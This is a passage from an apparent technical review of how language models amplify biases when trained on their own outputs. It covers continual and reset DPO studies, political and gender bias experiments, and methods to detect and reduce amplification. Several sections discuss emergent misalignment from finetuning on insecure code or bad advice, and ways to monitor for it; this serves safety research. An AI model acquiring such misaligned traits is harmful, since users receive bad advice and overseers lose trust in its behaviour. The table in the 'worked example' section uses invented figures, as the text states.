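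Bliss and superstitious optimism grew strongly under this training, misanthropy grew moderately, and harmful advice hardly grew. Superstitious optimism grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per cycle. In the early cycles, the models scored about the same as the original, so a difference too small for the judge to detect was enough to start the growth. The judge's coherence scores mostly stayed high, although the average sentence became much shorter by the fourth cycle. One model that had amplified bliss wrote about panic in short, soothing sentences, such as "You aren't the storm. You're the shore."

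When the team reset the model to the original before each DPO cycle, growth mostly disappeared. In the example, the share would start every cycle at 60% and have to rise above 70% within that cycle to exceed the previous model's. Under the most aggressive reset setting, with 600 pairs per cycle and a learning rate that didn't decay, scores rose slightly until the second cycle and then stopped rising.

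In another version of continual DPO, the rejected responses came from the model two generations back instead of the original model, and the trait again grew reliably. These labels reward whatever changed most recently, so in principle they could also prolong a change that began by chance. The experiment doesn't test this, because every run started with a planted trait.

In these experiments, neither continual training nor selection was enough by itself to produce much growth. Reset DPO used the same preference for newer output but produced little growth. Continual training on documents, without preference labels, produced none in Qwen3-4B, and continual SFT on hopelessness was as erratic as the reset version. Ren and colleagues' experiment on response length did show growth, and it also combined continual DPO with selection, in that case by a judge. Roe and colleagues didn't run a control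 using continual DPO with randomly assigned labels, so their results can't separate the effect of DPO from the effect of always preferring the newest model's output.

### Political bias in GPT-2

The earlier evidence for amplification comes largely from GPT-2, a much older model released in 2019. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) finetuned it on 1,518 American political articles, split evenly among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then had the finetuned model continue passages from the articles, 64 tokens at a time, and trained on the result. They repeated this for ten generations. A separate classifier, which performed well on human-written articles, sorted the generated articles by political leaning.

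GPT-2 leaned away from the left before any finetuning. From balanced human articles, it generated text that was 46.8% right-leaning, 47.9% centrist and about 5% left-leaning. Finetuning on those articles raised the right-leaning share to 54.5%, before the model had trained on any generated text. After the second generation, the share rose markedly under all three decoding methods (beam search, always picking the most probable token, and the milder nucleus sampling). By the fourth generation, one article critical of Donald Trump's immigration policy had become praise of his character.

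The paper also offers a theorem about when bias grows. It splits a model's parameters θ into an unbiased part and a biased part θ*ᵦ*, and measures how far the gradient of the training loss *L* points along the biased part:

$$c=\nabla L(\theta)\cdot\frac{\theta_b}{\lVert\theta_b\rVert}$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so a step with learning rate η changes them by −η*c* in the biased direction. If *c* is negative, the biased part grows, and by the theorem, bias is amplified when nothing in the loss counteracts this. This can occur even if the training data is unbiased, because other features of the text may happen to depend on the same parameters.

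The theorem says that bias grows when training pushes the model towards bias, which is close to restating what amplification means. It doesn't predict the sign of *c* for a given loop. When a model trains on its own unselected samples at temperature 1, the gradient averages zero, so *c* does too, and the theorem gives no reason to expect growth. The theorem is useful mainly for separating amplification from the usual causes of collapse, finite samples and a model's limited ability to fit its data, because neither appears in the condition.

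Wang, Wu and colleagues illustrate that separation with a simulation. They repeatedly fitted a curve to samples from the previous curve, giving more weight to samples that were likely under a fixed, biased curve. The fitted curves moved towards the biased one, but did not shift when the samples were unweighted. The weights are a form of selection, however, so the simulation shows the same effect as a filter. Bias grew without the usual causes of collapse, but the curves also became narrower in every generation, which means that variety was lost.

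In the language-model experiment, too, text quality fell as bias grew. It fell under all three decoding methods, and by the tenth generation the articles were largely incoherent. The classifier was trained on human writing, so its labels for incoherent text may be unreliable, but the shift to the right began well before the text had deteriorated that far.

The remaining argument for separate causes comes from the model's neurons. Across 66 versions of GPT-2, the weights of 553 out of 9,216 neurons changed in step with the right-leaning share, while the weights of only one changed in step with text quality, so the two groups could share at most one neuron. The comparison also rests on correlations, as the team didn't alter the neurons to test their effects.

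The team claims that bias amplification and model collapse can occur separately. Clearer evidence would be bias growing while quality held steady, but two accounts of this research disagree on whether that happened. The 2024 paper reports that keeping 10% human articles in each round, or training on all earlier data as well, preserved quality and even reduced the bias, which would suggest that the same measures prevent both problems in this loop. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification*, a summary from the company where several of the researchers worked, reports that none of the remedies stopped the bias from growing, even when collapse was under control, which would support the team's claim.

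### Gender bias in generated biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, report that bias rises before the usual signs of collapse. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on about 27,700 human-written biographies, split equally among 28 professions. The model then generated new biographies for five more rounds of training. In the "seeded" runs, it received the first 30 tokens of a human biography and wrote the rest at a temperature of 0.9. Because the biographies are short, nearly half the text in each round was still human-written.

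The team used several tests of gender bias. SOFA measures how much the probability of a stereotyped statement changes with the gendered term in it. CrowS-Pairs gives the share of sentence pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, so 50% means no preference. In a third test, the model reads a biography and chooses between two professions, such as nurse and physician. The accuracy gap is how much its accuracy typically differs between men's and women's biographies within a profession. The table gives the results of the seeded runs, with a control in which the model trained repeatedly on human text.

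| Round | SOFA, continual | SOFA, reset | CrowS-Pairs, continual | Accuracy gap, continual | Accuracy gap, reset | Accuracy gap, human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.509 | 0.509 | 57.8% | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 0.649 | 0.661 | 61.3% | 15.8 | 17.5 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 0.758 | 0.566 | 56.9% | 15.4 | 17.4 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 0.829 | 0.756 | 57.2% | 15.9 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 0.895 | 0.666 | 59.1% | 20.4 | 18.3 | 12.6 |
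| 5 | 1.020 | 0.656 | 55.6% | 19.4 | 17.9 | not run |

Under continual training, the SOFA score rose in every round and had doubled by the fifth. The CrowS-Pairs rate had returned to near its starting value after three rounds and ended slightly below it. The reported CrowS-Pairs percentages are consistent with a test of 320 pairs, which would give a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so most of the changes in that rate could be noise.

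The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. CrowS-Pairs counts only which sentence in each pair the model finds more probable, while SOFA reflects the size of the differences in probability. The differences between the paired sentences in CrowS-Pairs also grew, from 2.9 to 4.0. The model's preferences therefore grew stronger but were not stereotypical more often. That might happen to any model that trains for several rounds on one narrow kind of text, whoever wrote it. A control model trained on human text could settle this, but Proskurina and colleagues don't report SOFA or CrowS-Pairs results for theirs.

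The accuracy gap is the stronger evidence because it has a control. After the same number of training rounds, the gap was 20.4 points with generated text and 12.6 with human text. This average is calculated from the squared gaps for individual professions, and two professions account for about two-thirds of the increase in those squared gaps by the fifth round. For nurses, whom the model had to distinguish from physicians, the gap in favour of women's biographies grew from 9 to 43 points. For attorneys, with paralegal as the alternative, the gap in favour of men's biographies grew from 21 to 49 points. Both changes follow the stereotype. The gaps for other professions changed erratically. For biographies of models, the gap changed sign twice, and for those of physicians it went from 5 to 44 points and back to 12 within three rounds.

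These swings matter because the paper reports only one sequence of rounds per setting. In another continual version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. The accuracy gap rose to 18.8 by the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth, almost where it had started. By then the model scored 24.6% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. The gap may have shrunk partly because the model could no longer reliably tell the professions apart.

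The first seeded round gives some support to the claim that bias comes before collapse, because the accuracy gap and SOFA rose while the MMLU score barely changed. The later rounds are harder to interpret. MMLU had fallen from 42.1% to 33.8% by the fourth round, but it fell to 34.6% in the control, so narrow training explains most of the loss. The team also cites falling perplexity as a sign that the model was still improving. But they calculated perplexity on each round's own training text, so it may have fallen simply because the generated text became more predictable.

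### Feedback from users

Wang, Cai and colleagues began their news-article study with 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning articles, and the share of right-leaning prompts rose each round. They ran a reset version as well as the continual one. The table shows the share of right-leaning continuations by Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training text and starting point | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
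|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, continual | 55.9% | 63.3% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| Generated, reset | 55.9% | 62.2% | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| Human, continual | 55.9% | 57.3% | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| Human, reset | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.0% | 60.9% |

The first round of generated text had almost the same effect in the continual and reset versions. Bias then kept rising in the continual version but levelled off in the reset version. By the third round, generated text added 11.6 points over human text in the continual version but only 4 in the reset version. Text quality fell by about a tenth in the continual version, mostly in the first round, so the later growth in bias came with little further loss of quality.

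Changing the mix of prompts made the bias grow faster than in an ordinary loop when training was continual, but made little difference after resets. A second test, of whether models value qualities other than creativity, also showed a rising bias. The raw scores in that test all lay between 0.4 and 0.6, and the team stretched them to fill the whole scale, so the curves exaggerate the change.

Wang, Cai and colleagues found that the models' preferences grew while the difference in performance between groups declined. They measured this difference on mathematics problems, comparing accuracy on easy problems, which they assumed users ask more often, with accuracy on hard ones. The gap shrank as the models trained on their own solutions, but overall accuracy fell too. A gap can shrink because a model gets worse at easy problems, which doesn't benefit anyone. The team also tested a way of selecting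 training text that slowed the growth of the preferences.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the loops. "Natural" means that the bias came from the model's ordinary training, without anyone planting it.

| Study and loop | Each generation starts from | Selection | Data per generation | Trait | Model size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, SFT | Mostly the initial model | None deliberate | Tens of answers to 1,000 | Planted | 4B, 70B | Mostly persists or fades |
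| Roe and colleagues, documents | Initial model | None deliberate | Tens of documents or more | Planted | 1B–32B | Grows in 12 of 270 runs |
| Roe and colleagues, continual DPO | Previous model | Newest model always preferred | 40–160 pairs | Planted | 4B | Grows reliably for some traits |
| Roe and colleagues, reset DPO | Initial model | Newest model always preferred | Up to 600 pairs | Planted | 4B | Mostly persists |
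| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Apparently the previous model | Decoding, from mild to strong | 1,518 articles | Natural | GPT-2, at most 1.5B | Grows while quality falls |
| Proskurina and colleagues, continual | Previous model | Mild, temperature 0.9 | About 27,700 biographies | Natural | 0.5B | SOFA doubles in seeded runs, other tests mixed |
| Proskurina and colleagues, reset | Base or human-trained model | Mild, temperature 0.9 | About 27,700 biographies | Natural | 0.5B | Rises, then mostly fluctuates |
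| Wang, Cai and colleagues, continual | Previous model | More right-leaning prompts each round | 5,000 articles | Natural | 8B | Grows every round |
| Wang, Cai and colleagues, reset | Base model | More right-leaning prompts each round | 5,000 articles | Natural | 8B | Grows, then levels off |

Much of the disagreement is explained by whether each round of training starts again from the base model (reset training) or continues from the previous round's model (continual training). In studies that tested both, bias tended to rise early and then level off with reset training, while it more often kept growing with continual training. Exceptions include the biographies written from three examples, where the accuracy gap kept widening for four rounds with resets but eventually narrowed under continual training. The starting point for GPT-2 is uncertain. The 2024 paper describes further finetuning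 of the same model, but Wang, Cai and colleagues classify that experiment as retraining from the base model. If they are right, bias in GPT-2 continued to grow over many rounds despite resets.

A trait's origin could matter just as much. When the initial model lacks a planted trait, every reset removes it from the parameters, and training on a few dozen answers has to restore it. A natural bias is still there after a reset. In iterated learning terms, the prior favours natural traits over planted ones. In the ten-generation finetuning test, chains with very different starting data also ended up with similar values. This pull towards the initial model could therefore make planted traits fade while natural ones persist. It wouldn't by itself push a natural bias far above its original level, which would still require selection or some other consistent push.

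Mild selection may explain part of that push. If each generation were trained on samples drawn at a temperature of 0.9, a 60% preference in a single choice would grow to 67% after five generations. Beam search and deterministic decoding select much more strongly. Yet the bias in GPT-2 also grew under nucleus sampling, so strong selection can't account for the whole result.

How strongly each round changes the model is a more plausible factor in the conflict than data quantity or model size. Proskurina and colleagues updated all the parameters on tens of thousands of texts of one kind, and general knowledge declined even when people had written the texts. Roe and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Data quantity does not easily explain the conflict, because small samples made the planted traits unpredictable, but larger ones only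 stabilized them. Model size does not easily explain it either. The studies of natural bias mostly used small models, but bias also grew in the news experiment's model of 8 billion parameters, and planted traits seldom grew even in models as small as 1 billion.

The measures also differ in strictness. The accuracy gap in the biographies rose by about 6 points in five rounds, which might not count as amplification under a rule that requires a gain of 15 points on a judge's scale. A single sequence of rounds can also rise by chance and be mistaken for amplification. Anyone who had seen only the first run with 24 seed examples would have reported that superstitious optimism grows.

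None of these four studies tested a natural bias and a planted trait in the same training loop. A direct comparison would use one model, match the two traits in initial strength, and train on the same amount of text each round. It would test both continual and reset training, each with unselected samples and with samples chosen for coming from the newest model, and repeat every combination with several random seeds. If the natural bias grew after resets while the planted trait faded, the trait's origin would explain much of the conflict. If both grew only when continual training was combined with selection, differences in how the studies ran the loop would explain it.

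## How to detect amplification by tracking the training

Most of the multi-generation experiments measured a trait only at the end of each round, after sampling, selection and training had all affected it. Learning dynamics could help separate these effects because it tracks a model's probabilities during training. But the published experiments with this method concern hallucination, the side effects of DPO, and mathematical reasoning. Ren lists self-bias amplification among the topics of his chapter on finetuning, but he relies on the earlier paper on iterated learning for this topic, and the chapter's closing discussion reports no direct test. Using learning dynamics to detect amplification is therefore still a proposal, although researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

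### Measuring the trait at one choice

The basic measurement is the gap in log-probability between two responses that differ only in the suspected trait. To measure a habit of opening with a compliment, for example, a developer could write one answer and put either a compliment or an equally long neutral remark before it.

Length is harder to isolate. A long answer has more tokens, so its total log-probability is nearly always lower than that of a short one. If training made the model slightly more confident about every token, the long answer's total would also rise more, even if the model didn't write long answers more often. It is better to compare two continuations of the same text. The developer writes a complete short answer to each prompt and records what the model would do next. If it ends the response there, the answer is short, and if it starts a new paragraph, the answer is long.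 The gap is

$$m=\log\pi(\text{new paragraph}\mid x,y_{\text{short}})-\log\pi(\text{end}\mid x,y_{\text{short}})$$

If these two options take up nearly all the probability at that point, a model that continues 60% of the time has a gap of 0.41.

The measurement works best when each option is a single token. Suppose the model stops with a probability of 40% and otherwise picks one of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 3%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 would raise the share of short answers to 56%, even though the model was originally more likely to continue. The short answers should also be ones the model might write, because its behaviour after text it would never produce is poor evidence of how it usually behaves.

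Reading the probabilities directly avoids sampling noise. A developer who sampled answers instead would need about 1,000 from each model to distinguish a 60% tendency from a 64.3% one by two standard errors.

The developer would record the gap before training and at regular checkpoints, on training prompts and on prompts unrelated to the training data. If the gap changes only on the training prompts, the model may have memorized its examples, but if it changes on both, the preference has spread beyond the training data.

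Regular checkpoints matter because a trait can rise and fall within one run. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) finetuned five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on number sequences or mathematics solutions. Each model's training data came from a copy of that model instructed to favour a particular animal, and the team removed any text that mentioned the animal. Throughout training, they recorded the probability that the model would begin its reply with the animal's name, averaged over 50 fixed questions. In some runs the probability jumped and then fell back, so a single measurement at the end would have missed the change. When each finetuned model generates the data for the next round, though, the final measurement matters most, because the final model writes the next dataset.

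### What else to record

Tracking other responses helps explain a change in the gap. Reworded versions of the short answers show whether the change depends on particular wording. Irrelevant text, such as answers to other prompts or shuffled words, shows whether the model is becoming less confident in nearly everything outside its training data.

The developer would also save the model's most probable response to each prompt before training. During training, they would track the log-probability of the tokens in that response and of the tokens the model currently ranks highest. If only the second rises, the model's predictions have become more concentrated, but on different tokens from the ones it originally ranked highest.

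### Which training examples push the gap

Gradients can give an estimate of how much each training example contributes. For one small step on an example *z* with loss *L* and learning rate η, the gap changes by approximately

$$\Delta m\approx\eta\,s(z),\qquad s(z)=-\nabla_\theta m\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

The AKG decomposition describes this kind of side effect, with the gap as the observed quantity. A positive score *s* means that training on the example makes the model more likely to continue.

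The product is symmetrical, so if training on an example raises the gap, moving the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the gap lowers the loss on that example. The developer can therefore make this small move and measure how far the loss on each example falls. This requires evaluating each example twice instead of computing a separate gradient for it. If the training uses the Adam optimizer, which scales each parameter's update separately, the small move would need the same scaling.

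The average score matters for amplification, not the score of any single example. If the average is about zero for all the answers the model wrote at temperature 1 but positive for those that passed the filter, the filter is pushing the model towards longer answers. This comparison estimates the effect on the model itself, whereas OpenAI's audit compared the rewards of outputs with and without creature words.

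The closest precedent comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) finetuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code or on the same code presented as teaching material. Nadaf then measured the gap between a misaligned and an aligned answer of equal length, on questions unrelated to code. For each group of questions, Nadaf multiplied the gap's gradient by the direction of the first training step. This product correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the gap had moved at checkpoints up to step 375.

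Most of that correlation arose because the gap moves more easily on some questions than on others, whatever the training data. The gap rose on average with both versions of the code. A first step on ordinary chat data aligned slightly better with the misaligned direction than a step on insecure code did (cosine similarity of 0.023 versus 0.019). A score is therefore hard to interpret without the same score for control data. The evidence also comes from one model and a single-author preprint.

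### Control runs

The proposal needs at least two control runs with the same starting model, prompts and number of training steps. One trains the model on its own unselected samples, drawn at temperature 1. The other trains it on human text in which 60% of the answers are long, the same share as in the model's own output. If fewer of the human answers were long, the developer could mistake the resulting difference between runs for amplification.

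Yanagisawa and colleagues show why controls matter. As a control, they also trained models on data from a copy that had no instruction about animals. Averaged over all animals and models, the probability hardly changed, rising by 0.03 percentage points in the number-sequence setting compared with 3.0 points when the copy had a favourite. But the probabilities of individual animals still changed, and they changed more for animals the model already favoured. A self-bias may therefore shift more than most other tendencies under any finetuning. Each run also needs several random seeds to separate a consistent effect from drift.

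### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer suspects that a filter is making the model more long-winded. They train the model continually for three rounds on 5,000 answers per round, with five seeds for each kind of data. The readings below are invented.

| Training data | Gap before training | After round 1, training prompts | After round 3, training prompts | After round 3, unrelated prompts |
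|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples that passed the filter | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Unselected samples | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Human text, 60% long answers | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The final gaps have a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds, about what drift alone would produce with samples of this size. After round 3, training on filtered samples had raised the gap on training prompts by 0.52 more than training on unselected ones, about 16 times the standard error of that difference. The human-text control shows that the rise isn't a general effect of finetuning on these prompts. On unrelated prompts, the gap is 0.80, which corresponds to 69% long answers, so most of the preference for long answers carries over to prompts outside the training data.

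How the gap grows from round to round helps to identify the cause. Here it grew by 0.18 in every round, as it would with a filter that keeps long answers 1.2 times as often as short ones. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 would instead have multiplied the gap by 1.25 each round, so it would have grown by 0.10, then 0.13, then 0.16.

The developer calculates the scores for the first round. In the simplest case, each long answer scores +0.4 and each short one −0.6. The average is zero for all the answers the model wrote, +0.043 for those the filter kept and −0.055 for those it discarded. With 5,000 kept answers, the standard error is about 0.007, so the developer can clearly see the push before any training. The standard error would be larger than the push if the filter had kept only 100 answers.

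Finally, the developer samples 1,000 answers to the training prompts from the first and last models and counts the long ones. If about 60% of the first model's answers and 72% of the last model's are long, that would confirm that the change in the gap affects what the model writes.

### The pattern each cause predicts

The table extends this reasoning to four causes. Its patterns are deductions from simplified accounts of each process and assume that only one cause is present.

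| Cause | Gap over rounds and seeds | Gradient scores | Other recorded responses | Change that should remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random drift | Rises in some seeds and falls in others, with little change on average | Average close to zero, with a sign that varies between seeds | No consistent direction | Much larger samples |
| Low-temperature sampling | Moves away from zero in every seed, faster as it grows | Average has the same sign as the gap, even before filtering | The original top-ranked tokens gain probability | Sampling at temperature 1 |
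| Biased selection | Moves in the direction the filter favours, from any starting point | Average is zero for all candidates but not for the kept ones | Traits unrelated to the filter stay about the same | Keeping the same number of answers at random |
| Squeezing | Moves towards the original favourite, even if chosen and rejected responses show the trait equally often | Rejected responses push the gap towards the favourite, and chosen ones don't fully offset this | Most fixed responses lose probability, including irrelevant text, while the original top-ranked tokens gain | Leaving out the rejected responses |

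Low-temperature sampling and squeezing are the easiest causes to confuse, but squeezing can't explain a rise under ordinary SFT, which has no rejected responses. When several causes act at once, the developer would have to change one at a time and repeat the runs.

### Counting and judging samples

The most direct alternative is to sample answers and count how many show the trait. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) uses a Qwen model to sort finetuned models' answers into those that show a persona, those that don't, and degenerate text. The share of answers that show the persona, calculated for each subject area, is close to what users would encounter. The category for degenerate text keeps incoherent answers from counting as evidence of the trait.

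But counting can miss slow growth. A 15-point threshold like that of Roe and colleagues would not flag the filter in the worked example until the fourth round, when the share of long answers reaches 76%.

A model judge may also share the bias it is supposed to detect, as in Xu and colleagues' translation test. Agreement between judges doesn't rule this out. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.9 between the scores of Qwen 3 32B and GPT-4.1-mini, but two judges that both overrate long answers would also agree. A judge's scale can also be coarse. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different scores, so the share of answers below the cut-off depended mostly on how often it gave one particular score. For length, a token count avoids all these problems.

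Measures of variety and text quality can miss a bias that grows while the text stays fluent and varied. Perplexity isn't fully reliable even for detecting collapse, because a phrase that has already occurred ten times is easy to predict. Roe and colleagues therefore also calculated perplexity on short blocks of text without the preceding context, so that repetition couldn't lower it.

### Persona vectors

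A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports that the 2025 work found strong correlations between how closely training data aligns with a trait's vector and how much finetuning changes that trait. A developer could therefore flag a dataset before training on it.

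*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applies a similar idea during training. For each of seven traits, including sycophancy, honesty and confidence, the researchers wrote five instructions that embody the trait and five that contradict it. The difference between the model's average activations under the two sets gives the trait's direction. The researchers measured how far the model had moved along each direction at every checkpoint. The same procedure would work for length, and it doesn't require gradients.

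Persona vectors seem to persist through training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors from early pretraining checkpoints still changed the behaviour of the finished OLMo-3-7B-Instruct when the researchers added them to its activations. A vector from the first model in a self-training loop might therefore remain usable for several generations.

But shifts in activations can be misleading. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 versions of Qwen3-8B, each finetuned for a different trait, by measuring how each version's average activations on 50 neutral prompts had shifted from the base model's. A direction common to all the versions accounted for 52% of the size of each shift. After the researchers removed it, the shifts for traits with opposite effects on behaviour, such as caring for humans and acquiring resources,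 were no more opposed than those for random pairs of traits.

A shift along a persona vector could partly reflect finetuning in general. Subtracting the shift in a control run would help, but the remaining shift may still not match the model's behaviour. The log-probability gap avoids this problem because it measures the model's choice between responses, though it needs hand-written pairs of responses for each trait.

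### Tracing a trait to its training data

Data attribution estimates which training examples caused a behaviour, and retraining on altered data can test the estimate. Xiao and Aranguri applied data attribution to OLMo 2 7B, whose developers published its data and intermediate checkpoints. The model's DPO data contained 378,341 preference pairs, with responses from 20 language models and grades from GPT-4o. After DPO, the model complied in 7.6% of samples when a harmful request came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit, up from almost none before DPO.

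To find the cause, they subtracted the activations of the rejected response from those of the chosen one in every pair. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the direction of the new behaviour. They compared this ranking with one based on gradients and one from a language model that rated toxicity, then removed the top pairs and retrained. The table shows how often the retrained model complied.

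| Ranking method | Cost of ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | $30 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Gradients | $320 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Model judge | $500 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Random | none | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |

All three methods found pairs that mattered, but the differences between the methods are less certain. Random removal produced rates from 6.7% to 8.2%, so gaps of about a percentage point between methods could be noise from retraining. The larger gap between activations, where the rate fell to 2.9%, and gradients, where it fell to 5.8%, is more convincing.

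They also checked which of the 20 models had written the chosen responses in the highest-ranked pairs. Removing all data from the four most over-represented models cut the rate to between 1.2% and 3.3%, depending on the ranking method. In a self-training loop, a developer could similarly label each example with the model generation that wrote it, then compare the average score of the model's own text with that of text from other sources.

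To test attribution on supervised finetuning, Paulo and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which it gave misaligned answers to about 45% of test questions. They then estimated each example's effect with *influence functions*, which extend the gradient product to account for the curvature of the loss. Removing a random fifth of the data hardly changed the rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. These results are fairly reliable because the team trained 12 models per condition. Plain gradient similarity did nearly as well as influence functions and needs less compute, which supports using it to score examples for the gap.

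The most influential examples differed between models, so a developer would do best to recalculate the scores with the current model in each generation. The modest fall from 45% to 40% also shows the limits of searching for individual harmful examples. Training on only the least influential examples still produced a misaligned model. A habit that appears in 60% of a model's answers is probably at least as widespread in the training data, and the average effect of all the examples matters more than the effect of any small group.

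The choice of attribution method can also affect the result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) concludes that one family of methods may give an incomplete picture, and warns that people could pick whichever method supports their claim. A developer can guard against this by setting the scoring method and threshold before training starts.

### The cost of gradients

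A full gradient for a model with 7 billion parameters is a list of 7 billion numbers, or about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Storing one for each of OLMo 2's preference pairs would take more than 5 million gigabytes. Xiao and Aranguri therefore calculated gradients only for a small set of added parameters and compressed each to 8,192 numbers. The gradient method still took 128 hours on an H100 GPU, compared with 12 hours for activations.

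A developer can estimate the average push by scoring only a random sample of the examples. At the same rate, 5,000 pairs would take less than two hours. Larger models need more compute, however, and the developer would have to repeat the calculation in each round.

Ren notes that exact gradient products are often intractable in large models, and approximates them by multiplying the similarity of two tokens' prediction gaps by the similarity of their last-layer features. He used this approximation to predict the competition problems on which wrong answers would most hold back correct ones during RL. In two 1.5-billion-parameter models, five and six of the ten highest-scoring problems were among the ten most affected, compared with about two by chance. The approximation is useful for finding problems to inspect, but too rough to measure a small average effect.

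### When the gap moves but behaviour doesn't

The gap can change a lot without visibly affecting the model's answers. If it rises from −9 to −7, the odds of the trait increase more than sevenfold, but the trait still appears in fewer than one in 1,000 answers. Another problem is that the developer measures the gap on fixed short answers, which the model may no longer write.

In Nadaf's results, the first training step on insecure code pushed the gap towards misalignment slightly more than a step on the educational version did. Yet when the finetuned models wrote 400 answers each, those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. The order in the samples was, if anything, the reverse of the order in the gradients. Ren likewise names the difference between a model's confidence and its actual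 abilities as the main limitation of his analysis. A change in the gap is therefore better treated as an early warning that must be confirmed with sampled answers.

### Traits nobody thought to probe

Matched responses can only reveal a trait that someone already suspects. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes having finetuned models describe changes in their own behaviour, including ones that the training didn't target. These descriptions would still need checking against measurements, since they could be biased too.

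Attribution can also run in reverse, from a training example to the behaviours it changes. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) examined an example that teaches a model to refuse to write a story about murdering a warthog. As expected, the example made the model more likely to refuse violent requests, but it also made the model more likely to comply with requests about copyright, which would be hard to predict from reading the example.

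Xiao and Aranguri came closest to finding an unsuspected self-bias. They took a random sample of real user prompts and recorded how OLMo 2's activations differed between its answers before and after DPO. They then grouped prompts and preference pairs whose activation differences pointed in similar directions. One group showed that the model had begun to put section titles in bold. Another showed that it had begun to write longer replies to greetings such as "Hi", which they found without searching for length. A person still had to read each group to work out what its members had in common, and the sample could miss a habit that appears only on rare kinds of prompt.

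## How to prevent or reduce amplification

A remedy helps only if it acts on the step that strengthens the preference. If a filter favours long answers, changing the sampling temperature does not remove that bias. Most remedies also have a drawback, such as needing human text or extra samples, or making the model lose skills it has already learned.

### Mixing human text into the data

Including human text in each round's training data limits the amplification of a preference, such as one for long answers, because the share of long answers in the human text stays the same from round to round. Suppose 60% of both the human answers and the first model's answers are long, and a filter keeps the model's long answers 1.2 times as often as its short ones. If each model fits its data exactly, training only on the filtered answers raises the share of long ones to 90% in ten rounds, and the share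 keeps rising. If a tenth of every round's data is human, the share levels off at 82%. If half is human, it levels off at 64%, but the developer then needs as much new human text as generated text in every round.

It costs less to keep the original human data and add each round's output to it, as *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* proposed in 2024. In our example, the share reaches 68% after ten rounds. It grows slowly because each new batch is a smaller part of the total, but it keeps growing because the human part shrinks too.

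In the 2024 paper, preventing collapse meant keeping error from growing without limit. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a later result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when developers mix real and generated data. It suggests that lasting stability may require fresh real data in each round. The two results can both be true, because a model's error can stay bounded and still be higher than it would be with human data alone. Both results concern error, however, and a model's preference can grow while its error stays low.

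Wang, Cai and colleagues measured a preference directly. In their news experiment, accumulating data slowed the growth of the right-leaning share but didn't keep it as low as human text did. Accumulation didn't hold the bias back in Llama-2-7B under continual training, but on the creativity test it kept the bias close to its level with human data. They never saw accumulation bring political bias back towards neutral, although the 2024 study of GPT-2 had reported that it did.

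Adding text from another model works less well than adding human text. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote half of the data for a continually trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, the right-leaning share still rose from 61.6% to 71.8% in three rounds. When Qwen wrote only 20% of the data, the share rose from 60.5% to 69.9% in the first round and then fell to 67.4%. Training on less of its own text seems to have stopped the bias from compounding, but the model still ended up more biased than it began. When Llama trained on its own text, its continuations also became more right-leaning, so mixing the two models' output may have combined similar biases.

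### Sampling without sharpening

Sampling at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens avoids the push that low-temperature sampling gives toward outputs the model already favors, but adds more errors and odd wording to the data. In the ten-generation test by Guo and colleagues, higher temperatures preserved more sentence structure.

This setting doesn't prevent amplification by itself. Wang, Cai and colleagues used it for all the training text in their main experiments. With Llama-2-7B, a fixed set of prompts and no filtering of the samples, the right-leaning share still rose from 58.0% to 70.6% in three rounds. One possible reason is that each round trained on the same 5,000 samples five times, while the zero-average result applies only to the first step. The deterministic test may also have exaggerated the shift.

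### Removing examples that show the trait

If a habit is visible in the text, a developer can filter against it. For example, if a selection step keeps long answers 1.2 times as often as other answers, discarding one in six of the long answers it keeps exactly cancels the bias. OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data, though only together with other fixes. Under continual training, a filter doesn't remove what the model has already learned.

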